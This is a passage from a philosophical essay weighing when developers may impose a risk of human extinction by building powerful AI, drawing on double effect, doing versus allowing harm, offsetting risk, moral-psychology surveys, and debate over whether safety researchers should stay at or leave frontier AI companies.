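| Smith's right against normic risk | anything above zero, if extinction would need no special explanation |
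| Tenenbaum's rules | high enough to count as endangering people, unless the good is significant enough |

McCarthy gives no figure. The 77% comes from combining his rule with Bostrom's assumption that success would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. McCarthy could avoid this result by treating a large risk of extinction like exposure to high levels of radiation, which he thinks no benefit can normally justify. Nozick would probably forbid any serious risk of extinction, because nobody could compensate the victims.

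The two rows that cap benefits use the same theory and the same numbers. The risk limit in the first row is 9% rather than 10% because the company achieves no good if everyone dies. In the other row, the penalty for killing rises with every victim while the benefit stays capped, so eight billion deaths subtract eight trillion points and success adds at most 100. Anyone who adopts this theory has to decide whether wrongs add up without limit even though benefits are capped, and the answer changes the acceptable risk by a factor of several billion.

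On Smith's account, whether releasing an AI system violates people's rights depends on whether a disaster would be surprising in his sense. If developers do not understand why their system behaves as it does, an attack on them may need no more explanation than obedience would. The release would then violate everyone's rights even if the probability of extinction were one in a million. If extinction would require several independent safeguards to fail, it would be abnormal, and the release might violate no one's rights even if the probability were 20%. This makes the right sensitive to good engineering, but it would not reassure people who face a 20% chance of death.

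A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many people are in danger. With a limit of 5%, nobody may shoot a skier who has a 6% chance of being innocent, even to save ten people, but a company may take a 4% chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The natural correction is to lower the limit as the number of possible victims rises. If the limit falls in proportion, 5% for one death becomes one in 160 billion for eight billion deaths, and hardly any powerful technology could meet that.

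## Intention, foresight, and causing harm versus letting it happen

McCarthy suggested that the Sunday driver differs from the man with the revolver because only the gunman means to endanger his neighbor. People who build dangerous technology are like the driver in this respect. They do not want anyone to die, and they would gladly exchange their system for a harmless one that did as much good. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries about how much the lack of intent excuses.

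### The two bombers

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a man may defend himself with a blow that kills his attacker, provided he aims to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harm which someone foresees but does not intend can be permissible, for a proportionate reason, where the same harm would be wrong if he intended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, with four conditions for an act that has both a good effect and a bad one:

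- The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one.
- The agent must have a serious enough reason to put up with the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two pilots, each of whom hopes to shorten a war. The terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians and break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. If all the civilians escaped, the terror bomber's plan would fail, but the tactical bomber's would still work. The doctrine condemns the terror bomber and may permit the tactical one. Anscombe relied on this distinction between intended and foreseen deaths when she called the bombing of Hiroshima murder.

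Unlike the terror bomber, a company that releases a powerful AI system to cure diseases does not intend anyone's death. Its aim is good, and its plan works best if nobody dies. If the doctrine forbids the release, it must be because the company's reason is not serious enough to justify the risk.

The line between means and side effects is less clear than the two pilots suggest. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, so he could claim that he intends only for them to seem dead and merely foresees that they will die. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, but philosophers have not agreed on a principle that rules it out.

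Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. Quinn called this direct agency if the victims come to harm partly as a result. The terror bomber involves civilians in an explosion to influence their government, so his act is direct agency whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians. Quinn thought direct agency was sometimes permissible but took a larger benefit to justify.

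Quinn's version distinguishes between two releases that might look the same from outside. Suppose one company puts an untested system into public use because it needs millions of people to run into its faults. If a fault kills people, the company has involved them in its experiment for its own purposes. Another company releases a finished system whose benefits don't depend on the bystanders it endangers. Quinn would require a stronger justification for the first release, even if both carried the same risk.

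But direct agency is sometimes plainly right. A surgeon deliberately involves a patient in a dangerous operation, and a parent who throws a child from a burning building deliberately exposes her to the fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both *intend* to impose a risk of death, because that is how they hope to lower the risk the person already faces, so double effect can't explain why they may do it. The developers' good intentions therefore do little to support Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient. The comparison depends on whether the operation improves the patient's own chances and whether he agreed to it.

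### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson thought the doctrine was wrong to make permissibility depend on the agent's intentions. She imagined a pilot ordered to bomb a town containing both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks whether he may. It would be very odd to reply that he may if he aims at the factory, but not if he hopes the children's deaths will terrify the enemy. He needs to know how much the factory matters and how many children will die, and he can't learn either by examining his motives.

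Scanlon drew a similar conclusion in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He held that a bad intention shows a fault in how someone decided, but does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong. For example, a doctor who gives a patient the correct drug while hoping that it kills him is a terrible person, but she should still give him the drug.

One can defend the doctrine by looking at what people go on to do. If the civilians take shelter, the terror bomber will come back when the streets are full, while the tactical bomber will be relieved. Similarly, two developers might release identical systems, but one who dreads a disaster is more likely than one who doesn't care to switch the system off at the first warning sign. This is a good reason to care about developers' motives, but it doesn't conflict with Thomson's argument, because their motives matter here as evidence of how dangerous the project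 is.

### Why good intentions are not enough

The doctrine's defenders never held that a lack of intent was enough to make a harm permissible. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain and would be delighted if the patient survived. Relieving that pain is not a strong enough reason to cause a death, and she could use safer drugs.

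Walzer argued that people who foresee killing bystanders must also try to reduce the number of deaths, even if this means accepting some extra danger or giving up some of the benefit. International humanitarian law similarly requires armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, warn them of attacks when circumstances permit, and move them away from military targets where possible. A developer might similarly have to accept lower profits, a slower schedule or the loss of a lead over competitors. Warnings and evacuations would not help if the danger were to everyone on Earth, so the developer would have to take nearly all its precautions before the release.

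This requirement can forbid a launch even when its benefits are enormous. In Bostrom's example, waiting about nine years lowers the risk from 50% to 19%. A developer who launched at 50% would knowingly pass up a much safer way to reach the same good, unless the deaths during the wait were a strong enough reason not to delay.

The doctrine provides no way to weigh those deaths against the risk. Some critics therefore think that double effect adds very little, because other principles have to settle what counts as a proportionate reason. They seem to be right about dangerous technology. Developers who have shown that they do not aim at anyone's death still have to justify the risk, and consequentialists, contractualists and threshold deontologists will judge that justification as they would have without the doctrine.

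### Grades of fault

Criminal law also treats intention as a matter of degree. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that verdicts depend on both the defendant's state of mind and what he did. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The first two are often grouped as intent.

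| Grade | Attitude to the deaths | A developer at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to cause them | Builds a system in order to kill people |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain they will follow | Releases a system that tests show will kill people |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and runs it anyway | Believes there is a 10% chance of disaster and releases the system without a good enough reason |
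| Negligence | Fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never checks whether the system is dangerous |

Someone who knowingly runs a serious and unjustifiable risk of mass death is legally reckless. An executive who has publicly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10% cannot claim to have been merely careless. He can still argue that the benefits justified the risk, so whether the risk was proportionate to the benefits matters in law as well.

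Recklessness usually counts as less serious than intent, but the law makes an exception for extreme cases. In 1946 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a 17-year-old who had killed his friend without wanting him to die. He had put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, held it against his friend and pulled the trigger three times.

The grades also rank states of mind rather than the total wrong someone does. A man who plans to kill one person has a worse attitude toward his victim than a developer has toward the public. But if the developer takes an unjustified 1% risk of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and it would be strange to think the murderer did something worse just because his attitude was worse.

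Treating negligence as less serious than recklessness could give developers a reason not to find out how dangerous their systems are. Courts address this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact much as if they had known it. A developer who cancels a safety test for fear of the result should not be blamed less for being uncertain about the danger.

### Killing and letting die

People who want to launch sooner can reply that delay kills the patients whom the technology would have saved. To test this claim, we need to know how killing differs from letting die.

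Foot used that distinction, instead of double effect, to explain the trolley driver's choice. The driver must kill either one person or five, so he should kill one. A judge who could stop a riot by framing an innocent man must choose between killing one person and letting a mob kill five, so she may not frame him. Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch. If the bystander did nothing, he would let five die, yet most people think he may pull the switch and kill the one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and decided that he may not. Either way, the case shows that the distinction doesn't settle every choice.

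For Foot, a person does harm by starting a harmful chain of events or keeping it going when it would have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle in its way or failing to stop it. She thought that doing harm generally takes more to justify because it violates a right against interference, which is usually stronger than a right to be helped.

James Rachels objected to the distinction between causing harm and letting it happen with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and neither man has any justification. The distinction matters when there is a good reason for the act, such as saving others. You may leave one drowning child to save five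 others, but you may not drown a child to reach the five in time.

Quinn also argued that unless rights against interference were stronger than rights to aid, your body would belong to the community rather than to you. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this supports giving people some protected claims, but doesn't show why they should be claims against interference, since a rule that protected only the upper half of the body would also give people some say over their bodies. Fiona Woollard has tried to show why, arguing that something is really yours only if others may not intrude on it and you don't always have to use it for their benefit. This is a better explanation because it covers both the ban on harming and the permission not to help.

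It would also be a poor excuse for developers to say that their system, not they, did the killing. Byrne (2022), in *Increasing the risk that someone will die*, describes a gunslinger who is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie secretly swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk of death from one-half to two-thirds, and the gunslinger shoots him dead. There was never any chance that Annie would kill Ben, but she wronged him by making his death more likely. Developers who build the system that kills are more closely involved than Annie was.

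### Does delay kill?

The answer depends partly on who causes the delay. Jeff McMahan describes a man who learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give away 10% of his income to save people in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment. He may be selfish, but he lets the villagers die rather than killing them. In another of McMahan's cases, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy kills him by pulling the net away.

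McMahan thinks the difference between doing harm and allowing it depends mainly on who provided the help and whether it was already working. You merely allow harm if you withdraw help that you provided yourself and that either requires you to do more or has not yet taken effect. By this test, a company that keeps its own cure off the market merely allows harm. A government that stops the company from selling the cure does harm, because it removes help that somebody else was offering. Other philosophers classify the government's action differently.

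| Philosopher | A company holds back its own cure | A government blocks the company's cure |
|---|---|---|
| Rickless | Allows deaths | Allows deaths |
| Barry and Øverland | Allows deaths | Enables deaths, which is between allowing and causing them |
| Hanser | Allows deaths | Prevents a rescue, which is worse than allowing deaths if the cure isn't the government's |
| McMahan | Allows deaths | Causes deaths |
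| Quinn | Allows deaths | Causes deaths |

Nobody listed in the table would say that a company kills people by taking longer over its own product. But the company may still act very badly, as Jones did, if it could release a safe cure without giving anything up and doesn't bother.

Even if the cure would have arrived and the patients would have lived had the government never existed, that does not show that the government kills them. Shelly Kagan gives a case in which this test gives the wrong answer. A king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well if the king had never existed, but the king only let him die and did not kill him.

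The classification matters a great deal if causing a death is much harder to justify than allowing one. If we use Nagel's figure, each death from a disastrous launch counts fifty times as much as a death someone merely allows. A one-year delay allows 62 million deaths. To be justified, the delay must lower the risk of killing all eight billion people by at least the amounts below. The weight of ten for enabling is only an illustration, because Barry and Øverland give no number for it.

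| What the delay does | Weight of each death from delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds aid | 1 | 0.016 percentage points |
| Blocks aid from others | 10 | 0.16 percentage points |
| Causes the deaths | 50 | 0.8 percentage points |

The last row gives the same answer as a consequentialist calculation that counts only living people, because the weights cancel. So even if delay does kill, this argument can at most put both sides on an equal footing.

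Blocking help that somebody else is giving may not wrong the people who needed it. In one of Frances Kamm's cases, you are driving five people to a hospital for anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches the town. A healthy person is blocking the road, and you will be too late unless you run him over, which you are not permitted to do. Suppose you try anyway, and a police officer stops the car. The five die, but she has not wronged them, because you had no right to save them that way.

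A government that stops a launch is like this officer if the launch would wrongly endanger everyone else. If the developers are entitled to impose the risk, the government is more like the enemy who pulls away the net. So whether delay wrongs the sick depends on whether the launch would wrong the healthy, and we can't settle that by calling the delay "killing". The officer's defense would not apply to a ban on a treatment that endangers only the patients who choose to take it.

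Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise another problem for the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. They point out that almost anything we do may set off chains of events that harm people in the distant future. If causing those harms is worse than allowing others, we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh answers that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises somebody's risk beforehand. Driving to the shops may change who has an accident a century from now, but nobody can point to a person whose prospects it makes worse. The constraint against causing harm still applies to a dangerous launch, because the launch worsens the prospects of a child who could expect to live seventy more years.

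### What people say about such cases

Much of this debate relies on judgments about cases, so it matters whether people outside philosophy share them. In Knobe (2003), *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two versions of a story about a company chairman who approves a new program. In one version, he knows the program will harm the environment but says he cares only about profit, and 82% of readers said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other, the program will help the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. When 42 people read similar stories about an army lieutenant, the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help.

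The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two successful replications. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to 2,295 people in Germany, the largest random sample so far. They found that 90.5% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 7.5% said he helped it intentionally.

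This is awkward for double effect, which requires us to decide whether a harm is intended before we judge whether it is wrong. People may instead call a side effect intentional because they disapprove of it. Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015) attributes the "yes" answers about harm to emotion and the "no" answers about help to people's sense of what is statistically normal.

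The finding weakens the distinction between intended and foreseen harm less than it might seem to, because doing something intentionally is not quite the same as aiming at it. Someone can agree that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and still see that he would have been just as happy if it had been unharmed. The experiment suggests that the public would be unimpressed if a developer said after a disaster that the deaths were only a side effect. But the chairman was certain of the harm and indifferent to it, and people might judge a developer less harshly for anxiously taking a small risk.

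*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest trolley survey, which collected answers from 70,000 website visitors. Each visitor saw three ways to save five workers by sacrificing one person.

| Case | How the one person dies | Share who would sacrifice him |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | 81% |
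| Loop | The trolley hits him on a side track, and his body stops it before it can reach the five | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him in front of the trolley | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, though support for sacrifice was lower in China and Japan than in the United States. Support falls by nine percentage points when the victim becomes a means, and by another 21 when someone has to push him, as in Footbridge. If double effect alone guided people, Loop and Footbridge should get similar answers, because the victim's body is needed in both. Awad and colleagues caution that many people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended. Their visitors also chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

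Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested the effects of intending harm and of pushing the victim separately, with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Both made a sacrifice less acceptable in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. Pushing the victim lowered the average rating by between 0.6 and 1.1 points on a nine-point scale. There was clear evidence that the two factors strengthen each other only in Western countries. The researchers excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, often because they already knew such dilemmas, but each factor still had an effect when everyone was included.

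Small communities differ in how willing their members are to sacrifice one person to save several. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes people in a remote valley in Papua who were less willing to do so than Canadians, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance among farmers in Nicaragua.

These studies show that Western philosophers did not invent the distinctions. Wide acceptance doesn't make the distinctions correct, since most people in many countries once accepted slavery. But the studies can correct philosophers who appeal to what "everyone" thinks, because about half of Awad's visitors would push the man off the footbridge. A deontologist who treats the ban on pushing him as obvious needs an argument that will persuade the people who would push.

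We also can't learn much about risks to eight billion people from survey answers about five workers. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found that English and Chinese participants were no more willing to sacrifice one person when lives were at stake than when the trolley would only injure people without lasting effects. If their answers barely depend on whether people would be injured or killed, we should be wary of using such surveys to judge a risk of extinction.

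The wording of a question can also reverse the majority. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a response to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one plan was described as certain to "save" 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same plan was described as one in which 400 would "die", only 22% chose it. Surveys about delaying a cure would probably have the same problem, because the delay can be described as killing patients or as failing to save them. Kamm replies that the wording doesn't change which description is correct, because we can ask what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. Patients who need a cure that a company hasn't finished would have died anyway, while patients who need a finished cure that a government bans would have lived without the ban.

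## Whether it matters that someone else would do it anyway

Asking what would have happened otherwise can also help justify imposing a risk. If a rival would release the same dangerous system a month later, a developer who refuses to build it may save nobody. If the rival is more reckless, the refusal may even lead to more deaths.

### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams examined this excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the research will go on even if George refuses, and that the job would then go to someone without his scruples, who would pursue the research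 more zealously.

Utilitarians will tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams objected more to how obvious they find this answer than to the answer itself. He traced their confidence to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. If that is right, it makes no difference in itself whether George or the other man does the research.

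Williams thought it mattered a great deal to George whether he or someone else did the job. A person's deepest convictions make his life his own, and George would have to set his own convictions aside whenever somebody else's plans changed the calculation. He would lose what Williams called integrity, which means acting from his own convictions.

Consequentialists can count George's unhappiness as a harm, though a small one compared with a single gas attack. They can also point out that a committed racist has integrity in this sense, and that nobody should want him to keep it. Peter Railton gave a subtler answer in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He argued that consequentialists need not calculate before every decision, because people with deep commitments often do more good than people without them. They may keep such commitments as long as they would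 give them up if the commitments did more harm than good. This view allows for commitments like George's, but it does little to justify his refusal, because Williams built the case so that refusing has the worse results.

It is also unclear what George's integrity requires. If he is committed to there being fewer chemical weapons, taking the job furthers that commitment. His integrity requires him to refuse only if he is committed to not making them himself. The same ambiguity applies to AI researchers who entered the field because they feared what others would build.

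### Small and replaceable contributions

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a related excuse, that one person's contribution to a harm is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bowl. The next week, each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover replied that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, so each bandit has done as much harm as before.

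This argument answers an engineer who says that he is only one of thousands. It doesn't answer George, whose place someone else would take, because the villagers lose nothing extra if another bandit would have taken the same beans.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman's shot changes the outcome, so someone who judges each act only by its own effects would have to conclude that neither man did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The two shots form such a set, since the victim would have lived if neither man had fired. Two companies racing to build the same dangerous system therefore cannot each be excused on the grounds that the other would build it anyway.

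But Parfit did think we should consider what other people will do. In another of his cases, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place. You should save the ten. If you joined the four because you credited yourself with saving 25 miners, a quarter of the total, the ten would die and no more miners would be saved.

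The lesson about the miners is a problem for people who defend work on dangerous technology by saying that somebody else would do it. The same reasoning applies to the good a researcher does. If the next applicant would have done nearly the same safety research, the researcher can take credit only for the difference between her work and the applicant's.

### The careful developer

The most favorable version of the argument supposes that the person who takes part is better than the person who would replace him. Let s be the chance that a careful company is the first to build superintelligence, c the risk that its system would kill everyone, and r the same risk for its rivals' systems. If whoever comes first decides everyone's fate, the total risk is

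s × c + (1 − s) × r

Without the careful company the total risk is r, so by taking part it lowers the risk by

s × (r − c)

Suppose the company has a 20% chance of being first, its system would carry a 10% risk, and its rivals' systems would carry 20%. Taking part cuts the total risk from 20% to 18%, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths. If the company also gives its rivals safety methods that lower their risk to 19%, the total falls to 17.2%.

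The formula leaves out the company's effect on the race. Another strong competitor may make everyone else hurry. In the original example, if that pressure adds more than two percentage points to the total risk, the company has made people less safe, however careful it is with its own system.

The company also supplies its own estimates of c and r. When several companies each believe they are the safest, at most one is right, but all of them profit from the belief. The argument is therefore most persuasive to the people with the strongest motive to accept it, which is a reason to want an outsider to estimate c and r.

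### Cleaning a river and polluting it

Even a company that has the numbers right would be imposing a risk of its own. In the example, there is a 0.2 × 10% = 2% chance that its system kills everybody, and the company justifies this by pointing to the larger risk it removes. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when reducing one risk permits a person to impose another. They are mainly interested in people who fly and then pay to reduce greenhouse gases, but they develop their answer using examples about boats.

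A man's motorboat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. If he also runs a machine that removes 100 units, nobody's risk goes up, and he may take the trip. Now suppose the townspeople have paid him to remove 100 units. He does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is no dirtier than if he had done neither, but he already owed the town the cleaning, so it does not justify his trip.

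In another version, the man's neighbor Ned is about to go boating. The man pays Ned to stay at home and then makes an equally dirty trip himself. Again the river is no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity think the man acts wrongly. They compare the result with one in which neither man goes boating, so he gets no credit for stopping Ned.

They distinguish sequestering, which means removing a danger from the environment, from forestalling, which means preventing somebody else from adding to it. Planting trees to absorb carbon dioxide is sequestering, while giving people cleaner cooking stoves is forestalling. In their view, only sequestering can generally make an otherwise excessive risk permissible.

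Barry and Cullity's reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, adds that an offset has to protect the same people the original act endangers. If Greg pollutes one town's river and cleans another's, he cannot tell the first town that he has done it no harm. This requirement also explains why nobody may murder one person and make up for it by rescuing another. A company that risks human extinction is better placed than Greg to meet the requirement, because it endangers the same people its rivals do.

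The offset must also come in time. Barry and Cullity cite an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of about six months. If that person's offsets take effect a year late on average, other people lose only about four hours, because the gases stay in the air for more than a thousand years. But a company that releases a dangerous system cannot offset the risk with later safety research, because the launch may already have been fatal.

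In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey accepts the verdict about Ned but thinks Barry and Cullity's rule goes too far. In his main example, the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. Removing 100 units costs $100, and Ned would cancel his trip for $50.

| What the boater does before his own trip | Cost | Toxin left in the river | Barry and Cullity | Berkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
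| Removes 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units | Permitted | Not enough |
| Pays Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 units | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pays Ned and removes 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units | Forbidden | Permitted |

The last plan is best for the town and costs no more than the first, so it is hard to believe that it alone wrongs the townspeople. Berkey concludes that buying off Ned is wrong because the boater uses another man's wrongdoing to get his own trip cheaply, or to get a trip that nobody should take. Under Berkey's rule, a person must spend at least as much as sequestering the whole risk would cost, and must spend it in whatever way protects people most. If no machine can remove the toxin, the boater may not go at all.

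### Which side the developer falls on

Nearly everything a safety-minded AI company does to reduce the risk of extinction is forestalling. Beating a reckless rival to superintelligence is like taking Ned's place on the river, and sharing safety methods with competitors is like handing out cleaner stoves. Making its own system safer earns the company no credit, because it already owes people that, just as the man whom the town had paid owed the town. Repairing weaknesses in software that the world already depends on is closer to cleaning the river, but nobody knows how to remove two percentage points of extinction risk that way.

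Barry and Cullity's rule therefore counts against the company in the example. The company is first a fifth of the time, which prevents 0.2 × 20% = 4 percentage points of risk from its rivals. If we leave out both the company and the risk it prevents, the total is 16%. With the company it is 18%, so the company imposes two percentage points of risk, even though everyone is safer than if it had stayed out.

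This verdict seems too harsh. If the river has room for only one boat, and a man whose engine leaks 50 units sets out before Ned, who would have leaked 100, the town should be glad. Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is necessary to reduce the overall risk, although their rule does not allow it.

Berkey's own view is not much more favorable to the company, because no machine would make its trip safe. He accepts that one person's wrongdoing can permit others to do what would normally be wrong, as when a bystander injures an attacker to save the victim. But the bystander acts for the victim's sake, whereas the boater goes out for fun. An AI company can claim to be like the bystander only if it is in the race for the sake of the people it endangers. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that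 could approach $2 trillion. This does not prove that its motives are bad, but Berkey's principle suggests that a company that justifies itself by its rivals' recklessness should not grow rich from it.

Byrne defends offsetting in cases where a person raises the risk that someone will die without raising the risk that he will kill them. The careful company, by contrast, lowers everyone's risk of dying but raises its own chance of killing them from zero to 2%.

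### People who stay

Some people who work at AI companies defend doing so while agreeing that the danger is extreme. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In an essay about the move, he gave the technology these companies are building a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He did not think medical or economic benefits currently justified the risk. The only good reason he could see for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway.

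Carlsmith's case for Anthropic is mainly about results. He thinks a leading company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying the most powerful models and showing the public how they misbehave. He guesses that this outweighs the company's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. This reservation is large because a careful company may one day have to stop development. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has since removed a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks.

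He also asks whether it could be wrong to work there even if the results were good. He answers from intuition. He knows people who do safety work at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger, and their choices seem to him both useful and morally permissible. So he appeals to constraints as well as results, but he doesn't say what the constraint is or why these people don't break it. The intuition is also more convincing for safety researchers than for the people who make the models more powerful, just as George might feel differently about a job preventing leaks at the weapons laboratory.

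Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended such work in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He pointed out that he is married to Anthropic's president and is not neutral. Critics often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. Karnofsky rejects this description because he believes too many of the competitors do not want to slow down. He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which does not involve betraying a partner.

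He expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, less worried people would get the money and much of the talent, and the world would be worse off. He thinks people inside a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, make responsibility an advantage in hiring, and gather evidence about what the models do. He compares this with campaigns that persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which improved the situation without making it good.

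Karnofsky judges by its results a policy for everyone who thinks as he does. He accepts that littering is wrong even if one wrapper makes no difference, because the world would be better if people like him did not litter. This defense is stronger than "someone else would do it" because it also answers much of Parfit's point about acts that do harm together. The defense fails if the people who want to slow down include those who run the leading companies.

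Hubinger still works at Anthropic, although he estimates the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He believes the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. In that statement he described the danger but gave no argument for taking part. His colleague Samuel Marks came closer to giving one. Nolan reports that Marks said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which explains their conduct but does not by itself justify it.

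### People who leave

Hubinger and Marks were responding to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years helping train models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble" that people should take only if they are extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. He thought there was a better course, because recent accidents had made agreements between American companies more likely.

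So far the argument has been about results, and Coxon and Karnofsky disagree mostly about facts. But Coxon also objected that a private company should not be taking such a gamble at all, however good the odds. Better safety research would not answer that objection, because it is about who decides.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. But he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He said he worried about the future, because pressure to race leads people to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he had less to gain from the company's success than most of his colleagues, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

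*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, describes the fatalism Coxon found among colleagues who shared his fears. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon said he regretted his part in the race. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of powerful AI to build still more powerful AI.

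In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked researchers to follow Coxon. Bengio's work helped make modern AI possible, and he admits he spent years believing whatever allowed him to continue it. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that America must beat China, or that one company must beat another, because, he says, none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

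That reason is not quite an answer to Carlsmith, who agrees that nobody is ready and asks what a careful person should do when others will go ahead regardless. Bengio's better answer is that safety researchers can work elsewhere. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that stays under human control, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. If a researcher would do more good there, she should leave even if her old employer replaces her immediately. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, so he too has an interest in the answer.

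Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", which sounds like an absolute constraint. Taken literally, it would count against LawZero too, since building any powerful AI carries some risk. But he says he does not mean to pass judgment on those who stay, which fits better with an appeal to their consciences than with a rule that forbids their work.

### Would the others slow down?

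The argument about results depends heavily on what rivals would do if a careful company left. With the figures used earlier, the total risk is 18% if the company stays. Suppose the rivals' 20% risk would fall by a tenth for every year they delayed, the rate Bostrom uses in several of his examples.

| What happens if the careful company leaves | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 20% |
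| Rivals slow down by a month | 19.8% |
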